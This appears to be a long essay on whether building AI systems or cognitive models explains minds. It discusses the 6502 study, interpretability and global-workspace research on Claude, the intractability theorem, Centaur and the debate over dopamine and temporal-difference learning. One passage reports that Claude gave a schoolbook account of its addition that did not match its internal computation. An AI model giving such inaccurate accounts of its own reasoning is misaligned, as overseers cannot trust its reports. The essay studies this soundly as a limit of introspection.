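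Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an organism. They could record the state of every transistor in the processor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the cells of a human brain. They then asked whether the usual neuroscience analyses would lead them to the account that electrical engineering students learn, in which a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out with units such as registers and adders.

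One analysis imitated studies of brain damage. The researchers disabled each transistor in turn by fixing it in the "on" position, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 186 others stopped only one game, and 1,565 made no difference. The 186 belong to circuits for simple operations such as addition, which one game happened to need when the others did not. A neuroscientist who interpreted these results like those of a brain damage study might conclude that some of the transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

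Recordings of single transistors were also misleading. Some transistors switched on most often at a particular screen brightness, much as cells in the visual system respond to particular stimuli. But Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five examples they displayed had no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity over regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information flowed.

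Other methods did better. Granger causality, a statistical technique, tests whether past activity in one region helps predict future activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds intermediate results, but missed the influence in the other direction during *Pitfall*. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

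Jonas and Kording concluded that more data would not be enough for neuroscience without better methods and theories. They list many objections to comparing the chip with a brain. Brains are noisy, massively parallel and able to reassign functions after damage, and they evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. Jonas and Kording reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It is deterministic, it has one type of transistor where a brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and the experimenter can alter any part of it. They see little reason to expect methods that failed on the chip to do better on a brain.

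That reply is persuasive about the general methods but less so about the experiment as a whole. The games were only starting up, with nobody playing them, whereas a good experimenter would try to isolate a single operation. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. Treating the games as the chip's behaviours is also a problem. The chip reads the program that defines *Donkey Kong* from memory, so a search among the transistors could not have found it. The study is better evidence that these analyses can mislead than that neuroscientists would be unable to understand a processor.

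The study complicates the claim that people understand by making. The simulation was itself something people built, and it reproduced the chip well enough to run the games. Yet having a working copy did not reveal what the chip's parts were for. The original designers knew because they had chosen each part to do a job. Copying and designing are both ways of making a system, but only designing requires an account of how the parts contribute to the whole.

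The designers' account is also the explanation that Jonas and Kording hoped to recover. Engineers use the terms "register" and "adder" to lay out a chip, and the same terms explain how the finished chip works. Jonas and Kording remark that if they had known the processor contained adders, they could have looked for them. In this case one set of concepts serves both explanation and construction, as long as the builders used those concepts to specify the parts. The strong form of the separation thesis therefore cannot hold for information-processing machines in general, though it might still hold for intelligence.

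### Machines that nobody designed in detail

The makers of a large language model, a program trained to predict text, choose the network's architecture, the data and the training signal. Training then sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody chooses those numbers for a purpose. Cummins described this situation, in which people build a network without knowing how it does its task. The makers can run the model, copy it and measure every part of it, but they are closer to Jonas and Kording with their simulation of the 6502 than to the engineers who laid out the chip.

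Researchers have to investigate how such a system does even simple addition. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with components that are easier to interpret, traced how these influenced one another on a given prompt, and checked the results by intervening in the original model. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel computations. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out its last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95.

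When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it gave the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but it doesn't match what the researchers found inside the model. The model could have learned such descriptions from human writing, but it had to develop its own way of adding. A builder therefore can't find out how the model adds just by asking it.

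The case supports the first premise of the argument for separation, that performing a task and having a true account of the performance are different achievements, but it gives much less support to the separation thesis itself. The researchers' eventual account uses familiar concepts, such as an estimate, a last digit and a way of combining them. At the start, they lacked information about this particular network rather than the concepts to describe it. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so nobody knows whether familiar concepts will be enough for the rest.

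### A theory of the brain applied to a language model

Researchers at Anthropic have since gone further by borrowing a concept from theories of the human mind. According to *global workspace theory*, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that all the other processes can read. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes accessible information as the kind we can report, control and use for deliberate reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude has developed something similar through training. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences.

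They began by looking for internal states that the model could put into words. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it holds a long list of numbers, called its state, which is updated layer by layer until the last version determines the next token. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change to the state would alter the final state at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

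J = average of ∂(final state) ÷ ∂(state at this layer)

J is a matrix of sensitivities. Multiplying a state by J and then applying the model's normal output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point. Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to use a word from the influence of a particular context. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. It also gives each token a direction in the space of possible states. They call the states that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, the *J-space*.

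In one test the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the state lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps of this kind produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

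Workspace theory also predicts that routine processing does not depend on the workspace. To test this, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Information about the language was evidently also present elsewhere in the model's state, in a form that the model used to continue the text but not to answer questions about it.

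The J-space accounts for only a small part of what the state contains. When the researchers split the model's representation of a concept in two, the part inside the J-space typically held 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent. This is stronger evidence than the correlations that misled Jonas and Kording, because the researchers changed the states and predicted the new answers.

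*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work. They disagree about how much the comparison with the brain adds. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop workspace theory, think the theory gave the researchers a more concrete idea of what to look for than rival theories could have. They also point out large differences between brains and language models. For example, a brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a single pass through a language model runs in one direction.

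Dehaene and Naccache also see a parallel between the addition study and human introspection. People can often report the steps of slow, deliberate reasoning, but they tend to invent explanations for other things they do. On this view, the two Anthropic studies are compatible, because a model can hold an intermediate result in a form it can report and still give a false account of how it got that result.

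Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims that can be conflated when a model is said to have a "workspace". The weakest is that some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, and they consider the evidence for this strong. The second is that these representations form a single, unified stream, and they see only signs of this. The strongest is that the stream works as the theory describes, connecting separate specialised modules and broadcasting to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found such modules. The concept of a workspace therefore fits the model in some respects but not others, and using the term does not mean that the whole theory applies.

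Neel Nanda, who leads a team studying the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, is convinced that the model has something like a working memory but is less interested in whether it resembles a global workspace. He argues that engineers could have expected such a memory without a theory of the brain, because a model that solves a problem in several steps has to keep the intermediate results somewhere, and a consistent format lets many later computations use them. Nanda and two colleagues repeated some of the tests on a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual tests worked, but those on arithmetic and poetry did not, which he thinks may reflect mistakes by his team or a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so those questions gave no clear evidence of a separate intermediate step.

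Neuroscientists use the workspace concept to explain brains, and Gurnee and colleagues used it to explain a model. Both uses are explanatory, and neither shows that the concept helps anyone build a system. The concept's transfer from brains to machines is therefore not enough to count the workspace findings against the separation thesis.

One part of the study does bear on that, because a concept adopted to explain the model suggested a way to change it. If the model reasons with representations of what it might say, then training what it would say on reflection should also change how it reasons when nobody asks it to reflect. Gurnee and colleagues tried this by training the model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked for its reflections. Its behaviour improved in the original situations, without interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly.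 Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the J-space, and removing these representations largely reversed the improvement.

Nanda replies that various theories of how language models work could have inspired the same training method, so its success is only weak evidence for the global workspace theory in particular. His reply does little to support the strong form of the separation thesis, because the alternatives he has in mind also describe how the model works, and his preferred term, "working memory", is one that psychologists use for people.

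## Whether a model that predicts human behaviour explains it

Gurnee and colleagues applied a theory of the brain to a language model. Some psychologists work in the other direction, using a language model trained on people's choices as a model of the human mind. Van Rooij, Guest and their colleagues don't accept that a program captures how people do things just because it can predict what they will do in almost any experiment. They think AI can help explain minds by supplying concepts, proofs and simulations rather than artificial minds.

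### Makeism

Van Rooij and colleagues accept *computationalism*, the view that cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation. They reject a view they call *makeism*, which Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, break down into three claims:

1. People can make, or remake, cognition in a computer.
2. If they made it, they could explain it.
3. They cannot explain it unless they make it.

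All makeists think that making cognition is enough to explain it, and some think it is also necessary. Guest and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described reverse engineering in AI as proving "through building" that one has figured out how the human mechanism works. Computationalism implies that a suitable program could exist, but not that anyone could find it or would understand it if they did, so it does not imply makeism.

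Van Rooij and colleagues still see a use for simulations, as thought experiments that show what a proposed mechanism could do. Webb's cricket robot fits this description. Computational theory can also constrain psychology without simulation. Suppose a theory of planning implies that people solve a problem for which every possible method takes an astronomical number of steps. Since people do plan, the theory must be wrong as it stands, and a psychologist can look for the smallest change that makes the problem solvable in a realistic time.

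### The intractability theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues try to refute the first makeist claim with a mathematical proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to use machine learning to produce a human-like program. Ingenia can sample pairs of situations and human behaviours from a distribution D. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The only limit on the finished program is a maximum length, K.

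The proof represents each situation as a string of n binary digits, so n measures how complex the situations are. If people might display 5 of 100 possible behaviours in a situation, a program that picks at random will look human 5 per cent of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat this chance level by a *non-negligible* margin, which means one that shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With a margin of 1/n and situations of 1,000 digits, 5.1 per cent would be enough. The learning method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its probability of success is also non-negligible.

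The theorem states that this problem is *intractable*, meaning that no method can solve it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. When n is 1,000, a method that takes n² steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹.

The evidence for intractability is that the problem is *NP-hard*. NP is a class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one seems to take far longer. For example, a computer can quickly check whether a timetable avoids all clashes. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, because a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

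To show that Ingenia's problem is this hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a *reduction*, which turns a solver for one problem into a solver for another. They start from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples of a string x and a single digit y, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. It sounds easy, but van Rooij and colleagues take its intractability from Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. The reduction then has four steps:

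1. Suppose that a fast learning method for Ingenia's problem exists.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Run it many times, test each program it produces on fresh samples, and keep the best one.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it doesn't.

The method will almost certainly find a program that beats chance within a reasonable number of runs if a perfect program exists, and will find none if no program can beat chance. A fast solution to Ingenia's problem would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts the known result.

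Van Rooij and colleagues argue that machine learning cannot scale up to human-level cognition with realistic resources, so any system built in the near future is a "decoy" that will differ from people in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to broad capacities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that modelling the mind piece by piece would not help, because if engineers could make and assemble the pieces efficiently, they could also make the whole efficiently.

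### What the theorem proves

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replies that the proof changes the meaning of D. At first, D is the distribution of human behaviour in various situations, but in the reduction it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A learning method might work well on human behaviour and fail on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance, and then there would be no contradiction.

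Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, a person's chess moves have to follow the rules of chess. Learning is known to fail on some distributions, such as the outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their inputs in a way that is very hard to reverse. Nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything similar.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof's mathematics would be the same if human behaviour were replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If the proof were sound, learning to classify ImageNet would therefore be intractable, yet neural networks have learned to do it. The proof would even make it intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below a fixed value, which is easy. A class of problems can be hard in general and still include many easy problems.

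Guerzhoy answers a possible defence of the proof, that human behaviour is almost arbitrary because people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper. He argues that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. Without those steps, the problem may be impossible for uninteresting reasons, since nobody could predict what a person will write when encrypting messages with a secret random key. He adds that successful learning methods have built-in assumptions that suit their data, as convolution suits images. The proof doesn't rule out suitable assumptions for human behaviour, though they may not exist.

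The theorem still holds for methods that must learn from every efficiently sampled distribution. But Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known since 1984 that some easily computed functions are hard to learn, and the theorem doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them. For the same reason, it doesn't establish the minimum difficulty of building human-like AI, although van Rooij and colleagues claim it does. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to learn from any such distribution may make it harder.

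Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible, so the first makeist claim is neither proved nor refuted. Van Rooij and colleagues are still right that something can be possible in principle but infeasible in practice, and that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable needs to argue that it is feasible. Their case against makeism has to rest mainly on their objection to the second claim, that making a mind would explain it.

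### One behaviour, many mechanisms

Their argument against this claim uses Marr's levels to count the possible explanations of a behaviour, and doesn't depend on the theorem. If ten procedures would produce the observed behaviour and each could run on four kinds of hardware, there are forty candidate explanations. Psychologists usually compare only a handful. What the system computes is also uncertain. Someone who correctly sorts every list in an experiment might be able to sort any list, or only lists shorter than some limit the experiment never reached.

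Guest and colleagues argue that comparing the inside of a model with the inside of a brain does not solve this problem. They illustrate why with European attempts to copy Chinese porcelain. A copy succeeds if it is white, thin and translucent in the right ways, because a substance is defined by its properties. By contrast, two systems can perform the same computation with very different parts, or have similar parts and perform different computations. Researchers who infer a shared computation from a correlation between brain activity and network activity are therefore treating the mind as a substance like porcelain, which contradicts their own view that it is a computer.

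This shows that a match in behaviour or brain activity is not enough by itself to identify a mechanism. Other evidence, such as timing, can still make some candidates less plausible than others.

Van Rooij and Guest's *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns psychologists against treating AI systems as minds, treating prediction as explanation, and supposing that researchers can automate cognitive science. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* summarises these three mistakes. Guest illustrates the second with an example Cummins also used, tide tables that predicted the tides without explaining them. But accurate tables do give a theory of the tides something to account for, and defenders of predictive models see a similar role for these models in psychology.

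### Centaur

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). The researchers assembled a dataset, Psych-101, from 160 psychological experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Many of the experiments involved gambling, memory or planning. The researchers rewrote each experiment as text and used it to train Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They left Llama's own parameters fixed and added new ones, amounting to 0.15 per cent of the total, which they trained to predict people's responses but not the wording of the instructions.

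Binz and colleagues measured accuracy by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each choice a person made, so lower scores are better. On people whose data they had kept out of training, Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64 per cent for the actual choice. Models that psychologists had designed for the individual experiments scored 0.56, or about 57 per cent. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

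| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The last three rows show how Centaur did on experiments outside its training data. One was a familiar planning task with magic carpets in place of spaceships. Another was a gambling task with three options, where Psych-101 had included only versions with two or with more than three. The gap in that row is wide partly because the specialised model did poorly, since guessing equally among three options would score 1.10. Psych-101 contained no logical reasoning experiments, so Centaur's improvement over Llama on the logical reasoning task is better evidence that it learned something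 general about people's choices.

The researchers also ran Centaur through experiments on its own, feeding its choices back to it. In one gambling task it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar options to a similar extent. This is a harder test than predicting one choice at a time, because small errors can build up. The extra training also made Centaur's internal states somewhat better than Llama's at predicting human brain scans. But for people reading sentences, the improvement was tiny and statistically significant only when the researchers pooled all the network's layers. The porcelain argument applies to these correlations too.

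### The criticisms and the defence

*Centaur: A model without a theory* praises Psych-101 as a resource but makes three objections to Centaur. Binz and colleagues did not test the model severely, meaning in ways that a wrong model would be likely to fail. It lacks basic limits of human cognition, so it behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Even if it did behave like a person, it would be unclear what psychologists had learned from it.

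The second objection is the easiest to check. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. This is compatible with the *Nature* paper's report that Centaur helps to predict response times, because Binz and colleagues measured how uncertain Centaur's predictions were, not how long it took to respond. People are known to respond more slowly when a choice is uncertain, so Centaur can indicate which choices make them hesitate without having anything like the process that slows them down.

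Researchers at Zhejiang University argue that Centaur learned patterns in the answers instead of understanding the tasks. The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* calls this overfitting, and reports that they examined what happens when the instructions are missing. If a model can predict people's answers without being told the task, it must be using other clues, such as the person's earlier choices. But "overfitting" usually means that a model does badly on new data, and Centaur did well on new people and on several new tasks. The criticism is more persuasive about what Centaur relies on than about how well it predicts.

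Two other critiques concern what follows from accurate predictions. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's makers assume *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of, without defending it. But even a functionalist has reason to be cautious, because two systems that give the same answers may have internal states that function quite differently.

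Binz defended the model to The New York Times (2025) when the paper appeared. In an earlier experiment, people could predict the moves of human players in simple games but struggled with moves that a statistical formula had generated. Centaur showed the same pattern, predicting human players with 64 per cent accuracy and artificial ones with 35 per cent. Binz took this to mean that Centaur had picked up something important about human cognition. The result is good evidence that Centaur is sensitive to regularities in human choices. But a model trained on millions of those choices would probably show this pattern whatever its mechanism, so we can't tell from the result whether Centaur works the way people do.

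The researchers moderated their claims. Pirolli notes that they called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition in a 2024 version of the paper, but presented it as a step towards a unified theory in the published one. They had not responded to Live Science's questions about the Zhejiang critique when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking*.

A case study in the *Nature* paper is stronger evidence that prediction can teach psychologists something. In the experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe people's strategy in words. In its description, people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this description into a formal model, which fitted the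 choices better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur did.

The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly but the simple strategy did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. A revised model that weighs both considerations fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did, and unlike Centaur it is an explicit hypothesis about how people choose. However, the researchers tested it on the same choices they had revised it to fit, so it needs a new experiment. Centaur helped them find where their explanation was incomplete, but it did not supply the explanation.

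### Realistic tasks and simple principles

Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, make a broader case for using AI models in psychology. They want models that perform the same realistic tasks as people, and controlled experiments to reduce what the models do to simple principles. They do not defend Centaur, and they prefer models built around a theory to black boxes trained to reproduce experimental data. They think such black boxes may still help in designing experiments.

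Carvalho and Lampinen argue that simple experiments can hide the differences between theories. In one standard laboratory task, mice need about 10,000 trials to reach 67 per cent accuracy. Mice that explored a maze with 63 junctions learned an efficient route after about ten rewards. Carvalho and Lampinen warn against comparing the two learning rates directly, but a theory based only on the laboratory task could easily miss what the mice did in the maze.

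Research on planning shows how a realistic task can distinguish between two theories. Suppose someone who regularly walks north to a music school discovers a café just off the path. A theory in which people store predictions about where their actions lead explains why they respond quickly, but not why they can easily find the café when they want it. A theory in which they plan each route afresh explains how they find it but predicts slow responses. Because people are both quick and flexible, Carvalho and colleagues proposed that they mentally rehearse possible detours in advance and store the results. Testing this required a large virtual world, because planning in a small one is so easy that it looks the same as remembering. The model then predicted behaviour in a larger world that people could only partly see.

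A model can also help without being a theory of the mind. Neuroscientists had disagreed about whether the medial temporal lobe, a brain region important for memory, helps people spot the odd one out among complex objects. Bonnen and colleagues gave the pictures from earlier experiments to neural networks trained for vision. People needed the region only when the networks' representations were not enough to identify the odd object. Researchers had used the word "complex" for pictures that made quite different demands, and the networks provided a common measure of those demands.

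### Evidence that would decide the dispute

Van Rooij and colleagues also use computational concepts to explain the mind, so this is mostly a dispute about method and gives little support to the strong form of the separation thesis. The two sides disagree about how far performance can narrow down the possible mechanisms. Carvalho and Lampinen cite the *contravariance principle*, which holds that a model that meets more demands has fewer ways to differ from the natural system. Researchers could test this by training very different kinds of model on increasingly varied tasks and checking whether the ones that still match people become more alike internally. If they do, the principle gains support. If very different mechanisms still match people equally well, van Rooij and colleagues are right that performance reveals little about mechanism. Similar training data could also make the models alike,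 so the researchers would have to vary the data too.

We would still need experiments on people to show which mechanism they use. The most informative experiments would make a change for which two theories predict different results, with those predictions fixed beforehand. For example, if people rehearse detours in advance, keeping them busy between trips should make them slower or less able to find the café. A model that merely reproduces past choices may fail to predict this effect, as Bowers's tests suggest Centaur would.

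Finally, the explanation must still work when the model is simplified. Researchers would remove everything from a successful model except the proposed principle, then test whether the small model that remains predicts what people do in new tasks. If it does, the large model has helped produce an explanation that no longer depends on it. If every simplified model loses most of the predictions, psychologists may have to accept either that their principles are incomplete or that human behaviour has no compact explanation, as Marr suspected of some problems.

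## Theories that claim to serve both aims

If psychologists find compact principles behind human behaviour, engineers may be able to build with them. Several theories claim to serve both aims, and one that succeeded would refute the strong form of the separation thesis, at least for the ability it covered. It would have to use the same concepts to explain the ability and to build systems that have it. Shared terms would not be enough, because engineers and psychologists can mean different things by "reward" or "memory".

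### Temporal-difference learning

A rat that always gets food after a light learns to expect food when it sees the light. If an experimenter then adds a sound to the light and gives the same food, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The usual explanation of this effect, called blocking, is that animals learn from surprises, and the rat already expected the food because of the light. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) recounts that data on how animals learn predictions inspired *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s.

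A learner that predicts the sum of all future rewards would seem to have to wait for those rewards before checking its prediction. TD learning avoids the wait by comparing each prediction with the next one. After every step the learner calculates the TD error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward just received, and V and γ are the standard model's value function and discount factor. When the error δ is positive, the outcome was better than the current state's value implied, so the learner raises that value by a fraction of δ. When δ is negative, the learner lowers it.

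Suppose a light comes on, goes off a second later, and a drop of juice worth 1 arrives a second after that. Let γ be 0.9, and let the learner correct each value by half the error. All values start at 0, and the value of waiting for the light stays at 0 because nothing signals when the light will come on.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the light goes off | Error when juice is due |
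|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| After learning | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After learning, juice withheld | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

The first drop of juice raises the value of the dark second before it from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial, the move from light to dark therefore produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, before any juice arrives. Over many trials, the error shifts from the juice to the light. The dark second ends up with a value of 1 and the lit second with 0.9, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the light produces 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81.

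Recordings from monkeys showed the same pattern in neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning. The monkeys learned to touch a lever for juice when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate fell below normal exactly when the juice should have arrived. Schultz and colleagues concluded that the neurons signal an error in the prediction of reward. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a later task with several steps, in which the responses of monkeys' dopamine neurons also closely matched the size of the TD error.

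One equation thus serves as a learning rule for machines and as a hypothesis about what certain cells signal. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* calls the rule a cornerstone of most real-world successes of reinforcement learning. Neuroscientists, however, have to discover the reward and the states that engineers choose. For the states, Schultz and colleagues assumed that the brain has a separate signal for each moment after a cue, but they admitted that virtually nothing was known about how it keeps track of such intervals.

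### One prediction or many

The TD error above concerns a single number, the average reward to expect. AI researchers later developed *distributional* reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the whole range of possible rewards and their probabilities. One way to do this is to use many units that differ in how fast they learn from rewards higher than they predicted, relative to rewards lower than they predicted. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. A unit that learns equally fast from both settles at a prediction of 5, where its upward and downward adjustments balance. An "optimistic" unit that learns three times as fast from higher rewards settles at 7.5, and a "pessimistic" unit that learns three times as fast from lower rewards settles at 2.5. A reward of 5 then produces a negative error in the optimistic unit and a positive error in the pessimistic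 one.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, used recordings of single cells in mice to test whether dopamine neurons differ in this way, and reported strong evidence that the brain uses a distributional code. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity in a region of the primate cortex, including differences in how fast neurons learned from good and bad surprises. Engineers developed the concept to improve artificial agents, and neuroscientists then used it to predict a difference between cells that the older theory gave them no reason to look for. The original match is easier to explain as a shared vocabulary, because Sutton and Barto had drawn on animal behaviour from the start.

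### The dispute about dopamine

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to its cause. In their model, ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), an animal that receives a reward checks whether a cue came before it more often than chance would predict. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* gives the calculation as the strength of the memory of the cue at the moment of reward, minus that memory's average strength at all times. In the model, dopamine then signals that an event's causes are worth learning.

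Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in mice for which the two theories made different predictions. In one, mice new to the laboratory got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The TD error should be largest for the first few drops and then shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, dopamine release grew in every mouse. In another test, the researchers suppressed dopamine between the second of two cues and the reward. TD learning predicted that the mice would not learn the task, but all of them did. The researchers also did not see the dopamine response move gradually backwards from the reward to the cue, as the errors do in the table.

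Jeong and colleagues acknowledged that TD learning might fit their data with a different choice of states. But they objected that researchers have "unlimited flexibility" in choosing states, so the theory cannot currently be proved wrong. A machine's states are written into its program, so this problem arises only when the theory is used to explain an animal.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defended TD learning with their own experiment. They taught mice that an odour led to water 75 per cent of the time. One group then also got water without warning between these trials, and another got the same extra water after a different odour. Water was equally likely to have followed the original odour in both groups. But only the mice that got unannounced water licked less in response to the original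 odour, and their dopamine response to that odour fell much more than the other group's.

TD learning can explain this if waiting between trials is a state with its own value. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so the odour brings a smaller improvement. The predictions depend heavily on the choice of states. A model with no states between trials predicted no change, and a model that assumed the mouse timed everything perfectly predicted a fall in both groups, but both predictions were wrong. Qian and colleagues partly answered the criticism that TD learning is too flexible by using it to train neural networks that formed their own states. These states resembled those of the best handmade model.

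In 2026, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defended ANCCR by proposing that mice generalise between two odours that lead to the same water, which would protect the original association. This defence needs an extra assumption about how mice represent odours, much as Qian and colleagues needed one about waiting.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) raised a different problem for TD learning. Mice that waited about 60 seconds between trials needed 94 pairings of a tone and sugar water to learn the connection. Mice that waited about 600 seconds needed 9, so both groups took roughly the same total time. When the researchers rewarded only half of the tones, which doubled the time between rewards, mice needed about half as many rewards to learn. ANCCR reproduced the proportional effect of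 spacing, but the TD models the researchers tried did not, even when the learning rate was adjusted to the time between rewards.

In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) keep the TD error but argue that dopamine both changes what mice learn and makes them lick straight away. Even at the end of training, mice licked more on trials when their dopamine response to the odour was larger. If they are right, licking measures what a mouse predicts less directly than many experimenters assume.

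Most of this evidence comes from two research groups, each defending the theory it favours, and neither theory yet accounts for all of it. The outcome will not affect how well TD learning works in machines. If ANCCR is correct, an important engineering concept is the wrong explanation of dopamine. That would support the moderate form of the separation thesis but add little support for the strong form, because ANCCR is also an algorithm that engineers could use.

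### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian started from a difficulty with the usual ideal of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, but no real computer can work that action out in time for most problems. They proposed that designers should look for the best program that a particular machine can run:

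best program = the program l, among those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here V is the average score the program earns on machine M in environment E, including whatever it loses by being slow. A machine running this program is *bounded-optimal*. It may make many mistakes, as long as no other program for the same machine would do better overall.

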